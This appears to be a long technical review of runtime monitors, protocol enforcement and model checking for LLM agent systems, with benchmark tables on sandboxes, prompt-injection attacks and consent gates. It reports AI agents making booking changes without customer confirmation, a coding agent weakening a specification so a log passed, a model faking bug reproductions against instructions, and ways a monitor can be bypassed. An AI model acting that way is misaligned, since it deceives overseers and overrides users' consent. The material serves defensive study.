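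| Protection | Tasks completed with an approver | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed without an approver | Successful attacks without an approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels without monitoring of the shell | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
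| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

The approver in this test always decided correctly. Real users approve about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to an Anthropic figure that Kim and colleagues cite, and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Fewer requests may therefore lead to better decisions, but the researchers have not tested this.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Flowsh with an approver completed 67.8% of runs, compared with 77.5% for the sandbox that allows everything. It needed 0.4 approval requests per completed task instead of 9.7. In 21 of the lost runs, the cause was unrelated to labels. The task needed a program to keep running in the background, but Flowsh stops all programs when a command ends. Completed runs took 17% to 34% longer across the two sets of tasks.

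Without an approver, Flowsh completed 6 of 27 runs on office tasks that combine untrusted and private data, and all 24 runs on other office tasks. A developer who can split a job so that no agent needs both kinds of data may lose few or no completed tasks.

The policy in these tests also lets an agent send private data anywhere as long as it has read only trusted data. This stops attackers from causing a leak, but it doesn't stop a model from picking the wrong recipient by mistake. Kim and colleagues note that a stricter setting would catch such mistakes, but it would also lead to more approval requests and fewer tasks completed without an approver.

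## Enforcing a protocol while the agents run

A type checker establishes that a program follows a protocol by analysing its code. The flight agent's code is a short loop that sends text to a language model and runs whatever tool call comes back. That call depends on the model's weights, the text in its context and random sampling, so a type checker cannot determine which messages the agent will send. It can check the loop, but the loop allows almost any order of calls. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce the agent's part of the protocol while the agent runs.

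Session-type researchers had already met this problem with programs whose code they couldn't inspect. In *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, Bocchi, Chen and colleagues put a monitor around each participant. The monitor tracks that participant's local type and lets through only the messages that fit it. They proved that a network follows the global protocol if every participant behaves as if monitored, and that monitors don't change the behaviour of participants that already comply.

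Some monitors drop incorrect messages. Those in *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols* (van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre, 2023) instead raise an error, which spreads to the other participants. Neither choice is ideal for agents. If a monitor silently drops a request, the sender may wait forever for the reply, but if every error spreads, one wrong message from a flight agent also ends a hotel agent's work. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also assume that a participant is never ready to send and receive at the same moment. An agent that can either send its result or accept a cancellation breaks this assumption.

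### Forms of enforcement

Suppose the hotel agent may pay only after the traveller approves. A developer can apply this rule in several ways:

| Form | Before the traveller approves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | The agent has the payment tool and an instruction not to use it yet | The model may not follow the instruction |
| Reminder on each turn | Software works out the current state and tells the agent that it can't pay yet | The model may not follow the reminder |
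| Only legal tools on offer | The list of tools sent to the model doesn't include payment | The model may name the tool anyway, or give up |
| Rejection of illegal calls | The runtime returns an error and doesn't run the payment | The model may repeat the call |
| Mediator | Software carries out the protocol's steps for the agent | The task may need a step that the protocol lacks |

The mediator enforces the protocol most strictly, but in TraceFix's runtime comparison, agents completed far fewer tasks under it than under a monitor that left them free to work around tool failures.

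Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared four degrees of enforcement on the same tasks. A simulated user gave an agent a plan with ten steps, asked for the steps out of order over 44 turns, and changed the plan midway. The requests included traps, such as asking for a step too early or mentioning a finished step again. An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step correctly. Each figure comes from 128 episodes:

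| What the agent received | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning on each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction on each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, and a gate that refused illegal steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

An accurate record helped surprisingly little. In one episode, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done and then repeated it. The gate's advantage over instructions is less certain for the larger model, because the main scoring counted a booking code as a booking even if the agent quoted it while refusing. Under a more lenient scoring, that advantage was no longer significant for the larger model.

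The gate also depends on the software that identifies which step a request refers to. When another model reworded the requests, that software still identified about 98% of them correctly, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78% because a single misidentified request can make an episode fail. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from free text when something is due, the smaller model did worse with a gate that enforced the software's classifications than with no gate (55% against 63%). A developer should therefore enforce rules that software can check against reliable records, such as "no payment without approval", and be more cautious about enforcing rules that require interpretation.

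### Safety without progress

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that observes one run and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has only the steps so far, so it can't allow a violation in case later steps correct it, and it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Access control meets these conditions, but rules about information flow don't, because they compare several runs, and neither do liveness properties, such as every agent eventually getting to use the payment tool.

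A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. It can't guarantee that both results arrive within five minutes, for example, because it can't stop the clock or make a slow hotel server answer. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues make the necessary distinction between actions a monitor can prevent and actions it can only observe.

Schneider also showed that several monitors running together enforce all of their rules. Developers can therefore write a separate monitor for each rule, but the rules may conflict and create a deadlock. If one monitor requires the flight payment before the hotel payment and another requires the opposite order, neither payment can happen, even though each rule is reasonable alone. Developers therefore need to model-check the combined rules before deploying them.

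Even with compatible rules, refusing a call doesn't tell the agent what to do next. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, found that agents often repeated blocked calls over and over. Their system adds advice. From a written manual, a language model produces formulas in temporal logic, which can state the order of events. For a business trip, one formula forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance:

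¬(booked_train ∨ booked_flight) **W** checked_distance

Here **W** means "weak until". The part on the left must hold until the part on the right does, or forever if the right part never holds. An agent that does nothing satisfies this formula, so the specification also requires that a booking eventually succeed.

MENTOR then treats the task as a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. In each state, MENTOR marks calls that would make a violation unavoidable and calls that bring the agent closer to meeting its obligations. If the agent tries to book a train too early, it receives an error that quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance. The agent can't declare the task finished while the booking is missing, unless it has reached a preset limit on calls.

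Anand and colleagues counted a task as successful only if all five attempts succeeded. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 55% to 64%. They also tested a version that adjusts the model's next-token probabilities to make illegal calls less likely and useful ones more likely. This helped Llama 3.1, an older, smaller model that often failed to act on written advice in one benchmark. In another benchmark, AgentOrca, written advice worked better for all four models tested.

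Advice makes progress more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model may ignore the advice or a tool may keep failing. The guarantee against violations covers only the formulas, and there is no proof that they capture the whole manual.

### Protocol states in Concordat

*Concordat* (October 2026) presents a Python library by Milad Sikaroudi that combines two of these forms of enforcement. It offers the model only the tools that are legal now, and rejects any other call before it has an effect. The developer writes an agent as a class, a template for program objects, and states for each tool when the agent may use it and which state follows. The paper's refund agent has this protocol:

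| State | Permitted action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Verify the customer's identity | Verified, or denied if verification fails |
| Verified | Propose a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | A person decides | Refunded or denied |
| Refunded, denied | None | – |

The model can request the human decision but can't make it. Before the agent runs, Concordat checks that:

1. The protocol has at least one final state.
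2. Final states permit no further actions.
3. Every permitted action leads to at least one state.
4. The agent can reach every state from the start.
5. Every state has a path to a final state.

The fifth check finds dead ends, such as a "verified" state with no permitted actions, but it doesn't prove that the agent will finish. If a search tool can return either "found" or "try again", the path through "found" satisfies the check even if the tool returns "try again" every time. The protocol can therefore still have a livelock, which only a budget for tool calls will end. Concordat lets the developer set this budget. When one agent delegates part of a job to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's, so they can't both use the same part of the budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, which let an agent increase its own budget by delegating.

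Concordat turns off parallel tool calls because the set of legal tools depends on the state. In the "verified" state, one refund proposal is legal. If the model generated two at once, both would be legal in the state when it generated them, but the first would move the protocol to "awaiting approval", where the second is illegal. With one call at a time, the library updates the state and the list of tools before the next call. The drawback is that independent searches also have to run one after another.

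In the first live run, changing the list of tools led the model to treat an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi added an explanation to the prompt and listed the currently legal actions after each result.

### Checking a subclass against its parent

A subclass inherits its parent's tools and can add new ones, which might provide a way around the parent's rules. Concordat therefore requires that every run of the subclass, with the new actions removed, be a run that the parent allows. Whenever the subclass enters one of the parent's states, it must also be possible for the parent to be in that state at that point.

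The library checks this by following the subclass's steps while recording which states the parent could be in. Suppose a subclass adds an "instant refund" tool that leads from "start" to "refunded":

1. Both protocols begin in "start".
2. The subclass takes the instant refund. The parent has no such action, so it stays in "start".
3. The subclass is now in "refunded", where the parent can't be yet, and Concordat rejects the subclass.

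A fraud check between verification and the proposal would pass, because the parent stays in "verified" during the check and the proposal is legal from that state. The subclass must also leave every human decision to a human.

The test compares the names and order of actions, so it can't detect what a new tool's code does. A subclass could add a "send voucher" tool that starts and ends in the "verified" state and secretly pays the customer. The subclass would pass the test because the parent is in "verified" before and after. The payment service needs its own check on who may pay, as it does for other privilege leaks.

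### Customers who refuse to confirm

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Sikaroudi instructed the simulated customers to push back when first asked to confirm, for example with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

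The standard agent had the policy in its prompt and could use all the tools on every turn. The Concordat agent could use the booking-change tools only if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
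| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The differences in tasks passed are not statistically significant. With Haiku, only the standard agent succeeded in 13 runs, and in 11 of these the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after repeated pushback. Sikaroudi then told the agent to ask again instead of transferring the customer because of pushback, and used these new instructions in the gpt-4.1 runs. Since the model changed at the same time, the results don't show how much the instructions helped.

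The zeros follow from the design of the test, because the gate and the metric define consent the same way. The metric counts a change as unconfirmed if the latest message lacks an explicit yes, and the gate blocks exactly those changes. Both would accept "yes, but not that one", and neither compares the change the agent makes with the one it described. A confirmation button tied to the exact change would solve both problems.

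The better evidence is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead". When customers cooperated, neither agent running on Haiku broke the rule on any of the 50 tasks, so a test with only cooperative customers would have missed the fault. τ-bench's own scoring would often have missed it too, because it checks the final database rather than the order of events. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation received full marks because the booking had ended up as the customer wanted.

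### XFlow

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends enforcement from tool calls to shared data. A developer writes a protocol that mixes ordinary prose for the agents with rules for the software. A compiler rejects protocols that refer to missing states or assign an agent data it isn't allowed to write. At run time, an agent's output starts as a proposed value, becomes validated if it has the right form, and becomes committed once any required approval has arrived. In the travel system, the hotel agent could propose a room, but other agents would not rely on it until the traveller had approved it. If a committed value changes, the runtime marks values calculated from it as out of date and recalculates them.

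The researchers tested XFlow on τ³-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. They extracted rules from each domain's policy and counted how often the agent followed all of them:

| Model | Domain | Runs that followed the rules, without and with XFlow | Tasks solved, without and with XFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Retail | 96.5% → 100% | 65.5% → 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Airline | 91.8% → 100% | 61.2% → 62.0% |
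| Qwen3.5-9B | Telecom | 77.2% → 82.5% | 56.1% → 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Retail | 95.6% → 99.1% | 87.6% → 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Airline | 87.8% → 93.9% | 81.6% → 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Telecom | 63.7% → 100% | 99.1% → 100% |

DeepSeek's telecom result shows that task success can be misleading. Without XFlow, the agent solved almost every task but broke a rule in more than a third of the runs. Confirmation was again a weak point. In one airline run, the agent asked whether a passenger's date of birth was still correct, then changed the name on the booking, taking the answer as permission. With XFlow, the agent waited for the customer to agree to the name change.

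XFlow didn't remove every violation, so its protocols evidently didn't block everything the researchers counted as a violation. Its figures are therefore more informative than Concordat's zeros about how well a protocol covers a written policy.

### Monitoring without a global clock

Concordat's gate follows a single agent, so the order of events is clear. When several agents run on different machines, a monitor may be unable to determine which of two events came first, and each agent can act only on information that has reached it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions about the information that has reached an agent. The agent that owns a branch or loop evaluates the condition and uses the result to choose the next step.

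An event is visible to an agent if it happened at that agent, or if a chain of messages leads from it to that agent. Causal Past Logic (CPL) adds these expressions to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- `@A.x` is the value of *x* at the latest visible event of agent *A*.
- `@A(φ)` means that *φ* holds at that event.
- `Y φ` means that *φ* held at the agent's previous event.
- `φ S ψ` ("φ since ψ") means that *ψ* held at some event of the agent, and *φ* has held at each of its events since then.

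Suppose the flight agent may book only if the traveller has approved the trip and the approval still stands. Its condition could be:

```
@Traveller.date = date
∧ @Traveller( (status ≠ pending ∧ status ≠ withdrawn)
              S  status = approved )
```

The word `date` without a prefix is the flight agent's own copy. The traveller's agent sets the status to "pending" whenever it changes the date. It goes through these events:

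| Event | What the traveller's agent does | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the date | 14 June | Pending |
| 2 | Records the traveller's approval | 14 June | Approved |
| 3 | Adds a meal preference | 14 June | Editing |
| 4 | Sends a message to the flight agent | 14 June | Editing |
| 5 | Changes the date | 21 June | Pending |
| 6 | Sends another message to the flight agent | 21 June | Pending |

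If the flight agent has received only the first message, the latest event it can see from the traveller's agent is event 4. Both agents have 14 June, so the first line is true. To evaluate the rest, we go back from event 4. The status is "editing" at events 4 and 3, which the condition allows, and "approved" at event 2. The whole condition is true, so the flight agent books 14 June.

After the second message arrives, the latest visible event is event 6. The dates now differ, so the condition is false. If the flight agent copies the new date, the dates match again, but the condition is still false because the status at event 6 is "pending". The old approval therefore can't justify a booking for 21 June.

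The first case still produces the wrong booking if the traveller's agent changes the date while its second message is on the way. CPL determines whether the agent's decision was justified by what it could have learned, but doesn't check whether that information had since changed. Preventing this race would still require a lock on the date.

To evaluate conditions without a central log, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events of each agent are visible to it. It also keeps the relevant values and the truth of each part of the condition at the latest visible event of every agent. All this travels with every message. On receiving a message, an agent copies the entries for another agent only if the sender's count for that agent is higher. If the message from event 6 overtakes the one from event 4, the later arrival can't restore the old date, since 4 is less than 6. The agents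 don't have to store their full histories either, because

*φ* S *ψ* = *ψ* ∨ (*φ* ∧ Y(*φ* S *ψ*))

so the current values and the previous result are enough.

Bollig proved in Lean that this procedure gives the same answer as the definition of CPL. The proof covers the algorithm but not the Python program that implements it. For a code-review workflow with four agents, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB to each message. In a larger test with 32 agents, it added 17 KB per message. The times exclude encoding and sending the data, but they are tiny compared with the seconds a model takes to generate a request.

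Writing the conditions correctly may be harder than running them. In three runs, Bollig had a coding agent using gpt-6-astra write a condition with "since" from a short description. In one run, the coding agent put the operator outside `@A(…)`, so the condition referred to the wrong agent's history. The coding agent's own tests exposed the mistake, and all three final versions were correct for all 27 possible histories of three updates.

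### Combining different kinds of monitor

Temporal logic suits rules about order, but a rule about the text of a report is easier to write as an ordinary program. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a framework that lets different kinds of monitors watch the same agents. Adapters convert events from LangGraph, MCP and A2A into a common format, and each monitor receives only the details it needs. The framework translates the monitors' verdicts into a common vocabulary and can block a call if any required monitor rejects it.

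Ferrando tested this with scripted actions of an agent that repairs computer incidents. A temporal monitor called Reelay allowed a repair only if approval had come within the last six steps and a backup within the last three. It also rejected reports that other code had marked as secret. The second monitor, an ordinary program, checked where each report was going and searched its text for a password marker. Seven sequences of actions led to 34 tool decisions in each configuration, of which 6 were unsafe and 28 safe:

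| Active monitors | Unsafe calls that ran | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Reelay | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Reelay missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report that the other code had marked as harmless. The report monitor missed a repair without approval and one with an outdated approval. Ferrando chose the cases to show that the monitors complement each other, so the zeros are weak evidence of how many unsafe calls the framework would stop in practice.

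The events a monitor receives can matter as much as its rule. In a second test, the agent had approval to report on one incident and tried to report on another. The monitors blocked the report when the events included the incident's identifier, but let it through when they didn't. When the temporal monitor received only MCP events, it blocked both legitimate reports because it hadn't received the approvals given in LangGraph. Leaving out events can also make an approval look more recent than it is, because Reelay counts steps rather than minutes.

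If the rule is "no agent ever requests a payment without approval", a single unapproved request violates it permanently, even if the monitor blocks the payment. A gate that rejects every call after a violation would then also refuse payments that the traveller has approved. Ferrando recommends that the gate check whether the current call is permitted, given what has actually happened. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would be risky because it could erase a record that the traveller gave or withdrew approval.

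He proves that monitoring prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through a point where the framework can hold it back.
- The framework makes one decision at a time and completes the effect before the next decision.
- The monitors reject every call that would be unsafe.
- A rejection, or a monitor that fails to answer, really does block the call.

The second condition is the easiest to overlook in a system with several agents. Without it, the monitor can approve two payments that together exceed the remaining money, which is the same race that occurs with concurrent delegations of a budget. Checking and paying must form one step, or the monitor must reserve the money when it approves a request.

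AgenticRV itself adds little delay. A minimal LangGraph workflow took 0.22 milliseconds without AgenticRV, 0.92 with its adapter and 1.33 with one monitor. A guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 with eight. These monitors answered immediately, so a monitor that analyses long texts or runs on another machine would add more delay.

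## Judging what a successful check proves

A model checker that finds no fault has proved something about a model. Suppose a developer reports that TLC checked the travel system and that the booking agents can't deadlock. A reviewer can find out how much this means by asking five questions:

| Question | What to ask for | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model include? | A list of processes, shared objects, channels and steps | Two booking agents, the trip record and the payment tool |
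| What does it leave out? | Everything in the running system that is not on that list | Crashes, timeouts, retries and the lead agent |
| Which bounds did the check use? | Numbers of agents, requests and queued messages, and whether the search finished | One trip, one attempt per agent, search finished |
| Which properties did it check? | The formulas themselves | No deadlock, and nothing about double payments |
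| What ties the running system to the model? | Replayed logs, generated code or a monitor, with version numbers | Nothing yet |

The reviewer can then restate the result with its conditions: "With two agents, one trip and no crashes, no run of the model ends in deadlock." The conditions should include any assumption about the language model, such as Khan's assumption that the same inputs always produce the same output.

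Assumptions about the network are easy to miss. Most internet connections use TCP, which engineers call reliable, but Loncaric points out in *Practical TLA+ for Concurrent and Distributed Systems* that the receiving machine's operating system can acknowledge data that the program there never reads. If a model treats every acknowledged payment request as read by the payment tool, it leaves out a crash after the acknowledgment but before the read.

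### Why tools need bounds

Brand and Zafiropulo (1983), in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, studied finite-state processes that exchange messages through queues of unlimited length. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it can deadlock or whether a process can reach a state in which a particular message arrives.

No algorithm can always detect deadlock between processes that communicate through unlimited queues, because such a queue can serve as a computer's memory. A worker process can send the contents of the memory, symbol by symbol, to a relay process that sends each symbol back. The worker can change symbols as they pass, so one full circuit carries out one step of a computation. Both processes can be designed to deadlock exactly when the computation stops. An algorithm that always detected deadlock could therefore determine whether any program ever stops,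 which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The answer depends on how many queues have no limit:

| System | Can an algorithm always detect deadlock? |
|---|---|
| Any number of processes, all queues limited | Yes, by searching every state |
| Two processes, one of the two queues unlimited | Yes |
| Two processes, both queues unlimited | No |
| Three or more processes, at least one queue unlimited | No |

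Tools therefore limit the queues, as TraceFix does, or restrict what a developer can write. ZipperGen's language allows only deadlock-free workflows, so there is no need to search for deadlocks. *Bounded Reachability Problems are Decidable in FIFO Machines* (2021) identifies a class of systems with unlimited queues for which an algorithm can answer such questions, because the messages entering each queue follow a restricted pattern.

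A particular protocol can be checkable even though no algorithm works for every system. Brand and Zafiropulo note that many practical protocols never need more than a fixed number of queued messages. But even a small limit can leave a huge number of combinations to check. If there are three kinds of message, a queue that holds up to three messages can have 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 different contents. Three agents with a queue in each direction between every pair have six queues, which allows up to 40⁶, or about 4.1 billion, combinations. With a limit of ten messages, a single queue can have 88,573 different contents.

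A check with limited queues covers only the runs that stay within the limit. The simplest way to make the model match the system is to enforce the same limit at run time and model what happens when a queue is full.

The number of simultaneous requests in the model matters too. Loncaric, an engineer at Oracle, describes a proposed rule for removing drives from a storage system: a removal may begin whenever enough other drives hold copies of the data. In a model with one removal at a time, this rule looks safe. With several at once, each removal can depend on copies that another is about to remove, and all the data can be lost.

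Engineers often rely on the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that small examples can trigger almost all bugs. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for it. In that study, coding agents wrote TLA+ specifications for 48 existing systems, including databases and concurrency libraries. Model checking revealed 200 bugs, and half of the counterexamples had at most nine steps. But a search with a time budget favours short counterexamples, so these figures can't show how many long ones it missed. Loncaric describes an exception to the hypothesis, a fault in a Java sorting routine that appeared with an input of 67,108,864 elements. A proof that covers every size doesn't depend on the hypothesis, but it takes more work than a search.

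### Properties that promise less than their names

A reviewer should read the formulas as well as their descriptions. One invariant that Specula generated for the database etcd has the comment "Any committed entry is on a majority's durable storage". As printed, the formula requires only that each server has stored the entries it counts as committed. If one of five servers committed an entry that the other four never received, the formula would still hold.

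A protocol can also satisfy one sensible property and violate another. In an example from Brand and Zafiropulo, a user sends a request at the same moment as a server sends an alarm, and neither process has a rule for the message that arrives. The designers then add both rules, so every message that can arrive has a response and the protocol passes a check for missing responses. But after receiving each other's messages, the two processes deadlock, because the user waits for a result and the server waits for an acknowledgement, and neither will ever come.

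### A pass in which nothing risky happens

A property can also hold because the action it should control never occurs. This is called a vacuous pass. The following specification is meant to ensure that the hotel agent pays only after the traveller approves:

```
Init    == approval = "none" /\ holder = "free" /\ charged = FALSE

Decide  == /\ approval = "none"
           /\ approval' \in {"yes", "no"}
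           /\ UNCHANGED <<holder, charged>>

Take    == /\ holder = "free"
           /\ holder' = "hotel"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<approval, charged>>

Release == /\ holder = "hotel"
           /\ holder' = "free"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<approval, charged>>

Charge  == /\ holder = "hotel agent"
           /\ approval = "yes"
           /\ charged' = TRUE
           /\ UNCHANGED <<approval, holder>>

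Next    == Decide \/ Take \/ Release \/ Charge

NoUnapprovedCharge == charged => approval = "yes"
```

TLC visits six states and finds no violation. It also finds no deadlock, because the agent can take and release the payment tool forever. But `Take` sets the holder to "hotel", and `Charge` requires "hotel agent", so the card is never charged and no charge can lack approval. Schlapbach's theorem about the order of two tools was true for the same reason, since the later tool could never start.

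The reviewer can expose this by asking TLC to check an invariant that should fail, such as `charged = FALSE`, which means that the card is never charged. Here the invariant passes, which proves that no payment ever happens in the model. With the spelling corrected, TLC returns a run of three steps: the traveller approves, the agent takes the tool, and the tool charges the card. TLC can also report how often each action occurred, which is a quick way to find other actions that never did.

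The reviewer can also remove the safeguard by deleting the line `approval = "yes"` from `Charge`. The property should then fail. In the misspelled version it still passes, so the check can't distinguish a payment tool that requires approval from one that doesn't. In the corrected version, TLC finds the fault in two steps. This test is stricter because it also catches a property that is too weak to rule out the fault.

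To keep searches small, Specula can deliberately exclude an action from a model by setting its limit to zero, for example so that servers never crash. This is reasonable if another model covers crashes, and the reviewer should ask to see that model.

### Comparing the model with the running system

The usual way to test whether a model matches a program is trace validation, which compares recorded runs with the specification. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes the procedure:

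1. Developers add logging to the program, so that it records the steps that appear in the specification.
2. They run the program and merge the records into one file.
3. TLC checks whether the specification allows a run that matches the file.

Suppose a model of the travel system treats "read the date and book the flight" as one step. A booking in this model always uses the current date, so TLC can't match the last event in a log of the wrong booking and rejects the log. The developer learns that reading and booking need to be separate steps. A log in which nobody changed the date would have fitted the faulty model, so testers should record runs in which agents compete for the same data.

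Trace validation gives no formal guarantee, because it covers only the recorded runs. It also can't show whether a specification allows too much, since a specification that permits every step in every state would accept any log.

Specula's coding agents exploited this. In one case, a log from the storage system Kudu didn't fit the specification, so the agent changed the specification to let a server overwrite the end of its stored log at any time. The recorded run then passed, but checking the invariants with TLC showed that a delayed message could now delete a committed entry. The correct repair allows overwriting only where entries conflict. Replaying logs can catch a model that allows too little, but catching one that allows too much requires checking an invariant that covers the excess behavior.

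A monitor can make the same comparison while the system runs. If it observes an event that the model doesn't allow, the earlier check doesn't cover that run, whether the fault is in the program or in the model. Developers should repeat the comparison after changing the code, the tools or the agents' permissions.

A refinement proof maps every state of a detailed specification to a state of a simpler one. Each detailed step must then correspond to a permitted simple step or to no change. For example, a simple specification might only allow the number of charges for a booking to go from 0 to 1. In the detailed specification, the payment tool receives the request, charges the card, stores a receipt and replies. Charging the card corresponds to the one simple step, and the other steps leave the count unchanged. If the tool can crash before storing the receipt, restart and charge the card again,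 the count goes from 1 to 2. The simple specification doesn't permit that step, so the proof fails at the second charge.

TLC can check that a detailed specification refines a more abstract one for a bounded model, but it doesn't check that the program matches the detailed specification. Proofs about the source code can show this. In his 2025 lectures, Loncaric called such proofs prohibitively difficult for all but the most critical code. Coding agents have since made specifications easier to write, so his estimate may be too pessimistic.

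### Specifications written by language models

Language models now write many of the specifications that a reviewer will see. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested how well such specifications match eleven real systems. Conformance is the share of the program's logged actions that replay without an error, and the invariant score is the share of required properties that hold. The 2026 rows below come from the Specula experiments, which used the same measures on five other systems:

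| Year | Model and method | System | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, from the source code | Spinlock (a simple lock) | 100% | 100% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, from the source code | etcd's Raft code | 8% | 69% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, translating each statement | etcd's Raft code | 15% | 92% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 as a plain coding agent | Five systems | 70% | 84% |
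| 2026 | Specula with Opus 4.8 | Five systems | 100% | 100% |
| 2026 | Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | Five systems | 90% | 90% |
| 2026 | Specula with Haiku 4.5 | Five systems | 51% | 17% |

Raft is a protocol for keeping logs identical across several servers. Sonnet 4's specification of it satisfied 69% of the invariants, but TLC could run only 25% of its actions without an error. Some of the invariants may therefore have held only because the actions that could violate them didn't run. None of the other three models tested from the source code passed the syntax check for this system.

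SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* reports that recent leading models wrote nearly perfect syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The models tended to reproduce textbook versions of a protocol. Their specifications allowed states that the real system never reaches and missed others that it always reaches.

The bugs Specula found are better evidence than its perfect scores on SysMoBench, because several researchers worked on both projects and Specula repairs its specifications with the same kinds of test that the benchmark uses for scoring. For the 14 systems checked with the latest version, Specula reproduced all 136 reported bugs in the running code, so those faults are real, but reproducing bugs doesn't measure how many others Specula missed. With Sonnet 4.6, the specifications scored 90%, but Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs that it found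 with Opus 4.8. A specification can therefore score well without including the details that a fault depends on.

Sonnet 4.6 also faked six reproductions by putting the running system into an illegal state, which the model's instructions forbade. A reviewer should check that a reproduced fault begins with inputs that a real client could send.

All of these specifications started from existing code. The evidence on specifications written from a plain-language description is older. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, none of them from 2026. With the best prompting method for each measure, 26.6% of the specifications from 25 open-weight models had valid syntax and 8.6% passed TLC. Three of the four methods scored zero with TLC, partly because of missing modules and conflicts between directories, so the test set-up may have caused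 some of the failures. Opus 4.6 did much better in TraceFix, where most first drafts passed, though a draft can pass TLC and still leave out part of the task.

In Specula's 48 projects, 99.1% of the invariants were safety properties. The reviewer should ask separately about liveness when agents might argue or retry forever.

### When agents have to agree

Some limits apply even to a perfect model of the system. Suppose a flight agent, a hotel agent and a car agent each hold a provisional booking and must all either confirm or cancel. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved in 1985 that no protocol can guarantee a decision if:

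- each process follows a deterministic program;
- every message arrives, but may take any length of time;
- the processes have no timeouts and can't tell a stopped process from a slow one;
- one process may stop without warning.

The proof constructs a run that never ends:

1. Some starting situation leaves the outcome open. Otherwise, there would be two starts that differ only in one agent's vote, with one leading to "confirm" and the other to "cancel". If that agent stopped before sending anything, the others couldn't tell which start they were in, so they would decide the same way in both.
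2. From any open situation, and for any message still waiting, some order of events delivers that message and leaves the outcome open.
3. Repeating step 2 forever gives every agent its turn and delivers every message, but nobody ever decides.

The theorem proves that such a run exists but does not show how often it happens. It also suggests remedies. Random choices can lead to a decision with probability 1. If messages normally arrive within a known time, the lead agent can instead use a timeout. However, the car agent may merely be slow and confirm after the others have cancelled, so the booking service has to reject late confirmations.

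kirancodes.me's *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* applies the theorem to coding agents and argues that smarter models can't remove the limit. The proof supports this. It allows each process unlimited memory and any rule for choosing its next step. However capable an agent is, it can't tell a stopped partner from a slow one if all it has is silence. But the theorem covers only deterministic protocols, and language models usually sample their output at random. This takes them outside the theorem without giving them a protocol that works. Most agent systems also have clocks. Better assumptions about timing can therefore remove the limit even though better models can't.

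The essay also uses a theorem about Byzantine agents, which may behave in any way, and counts an agent that misunderstands its prompt as Byzantine. The essay misprints the theorem's bound by one. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the correct condition, which is that *N* agents can tolerate *B* Byzantine ones if and only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, so four agents can tolerate one. A more capable model can't change this bound, but it may reduce *B* by misunderstanding prompts less often.

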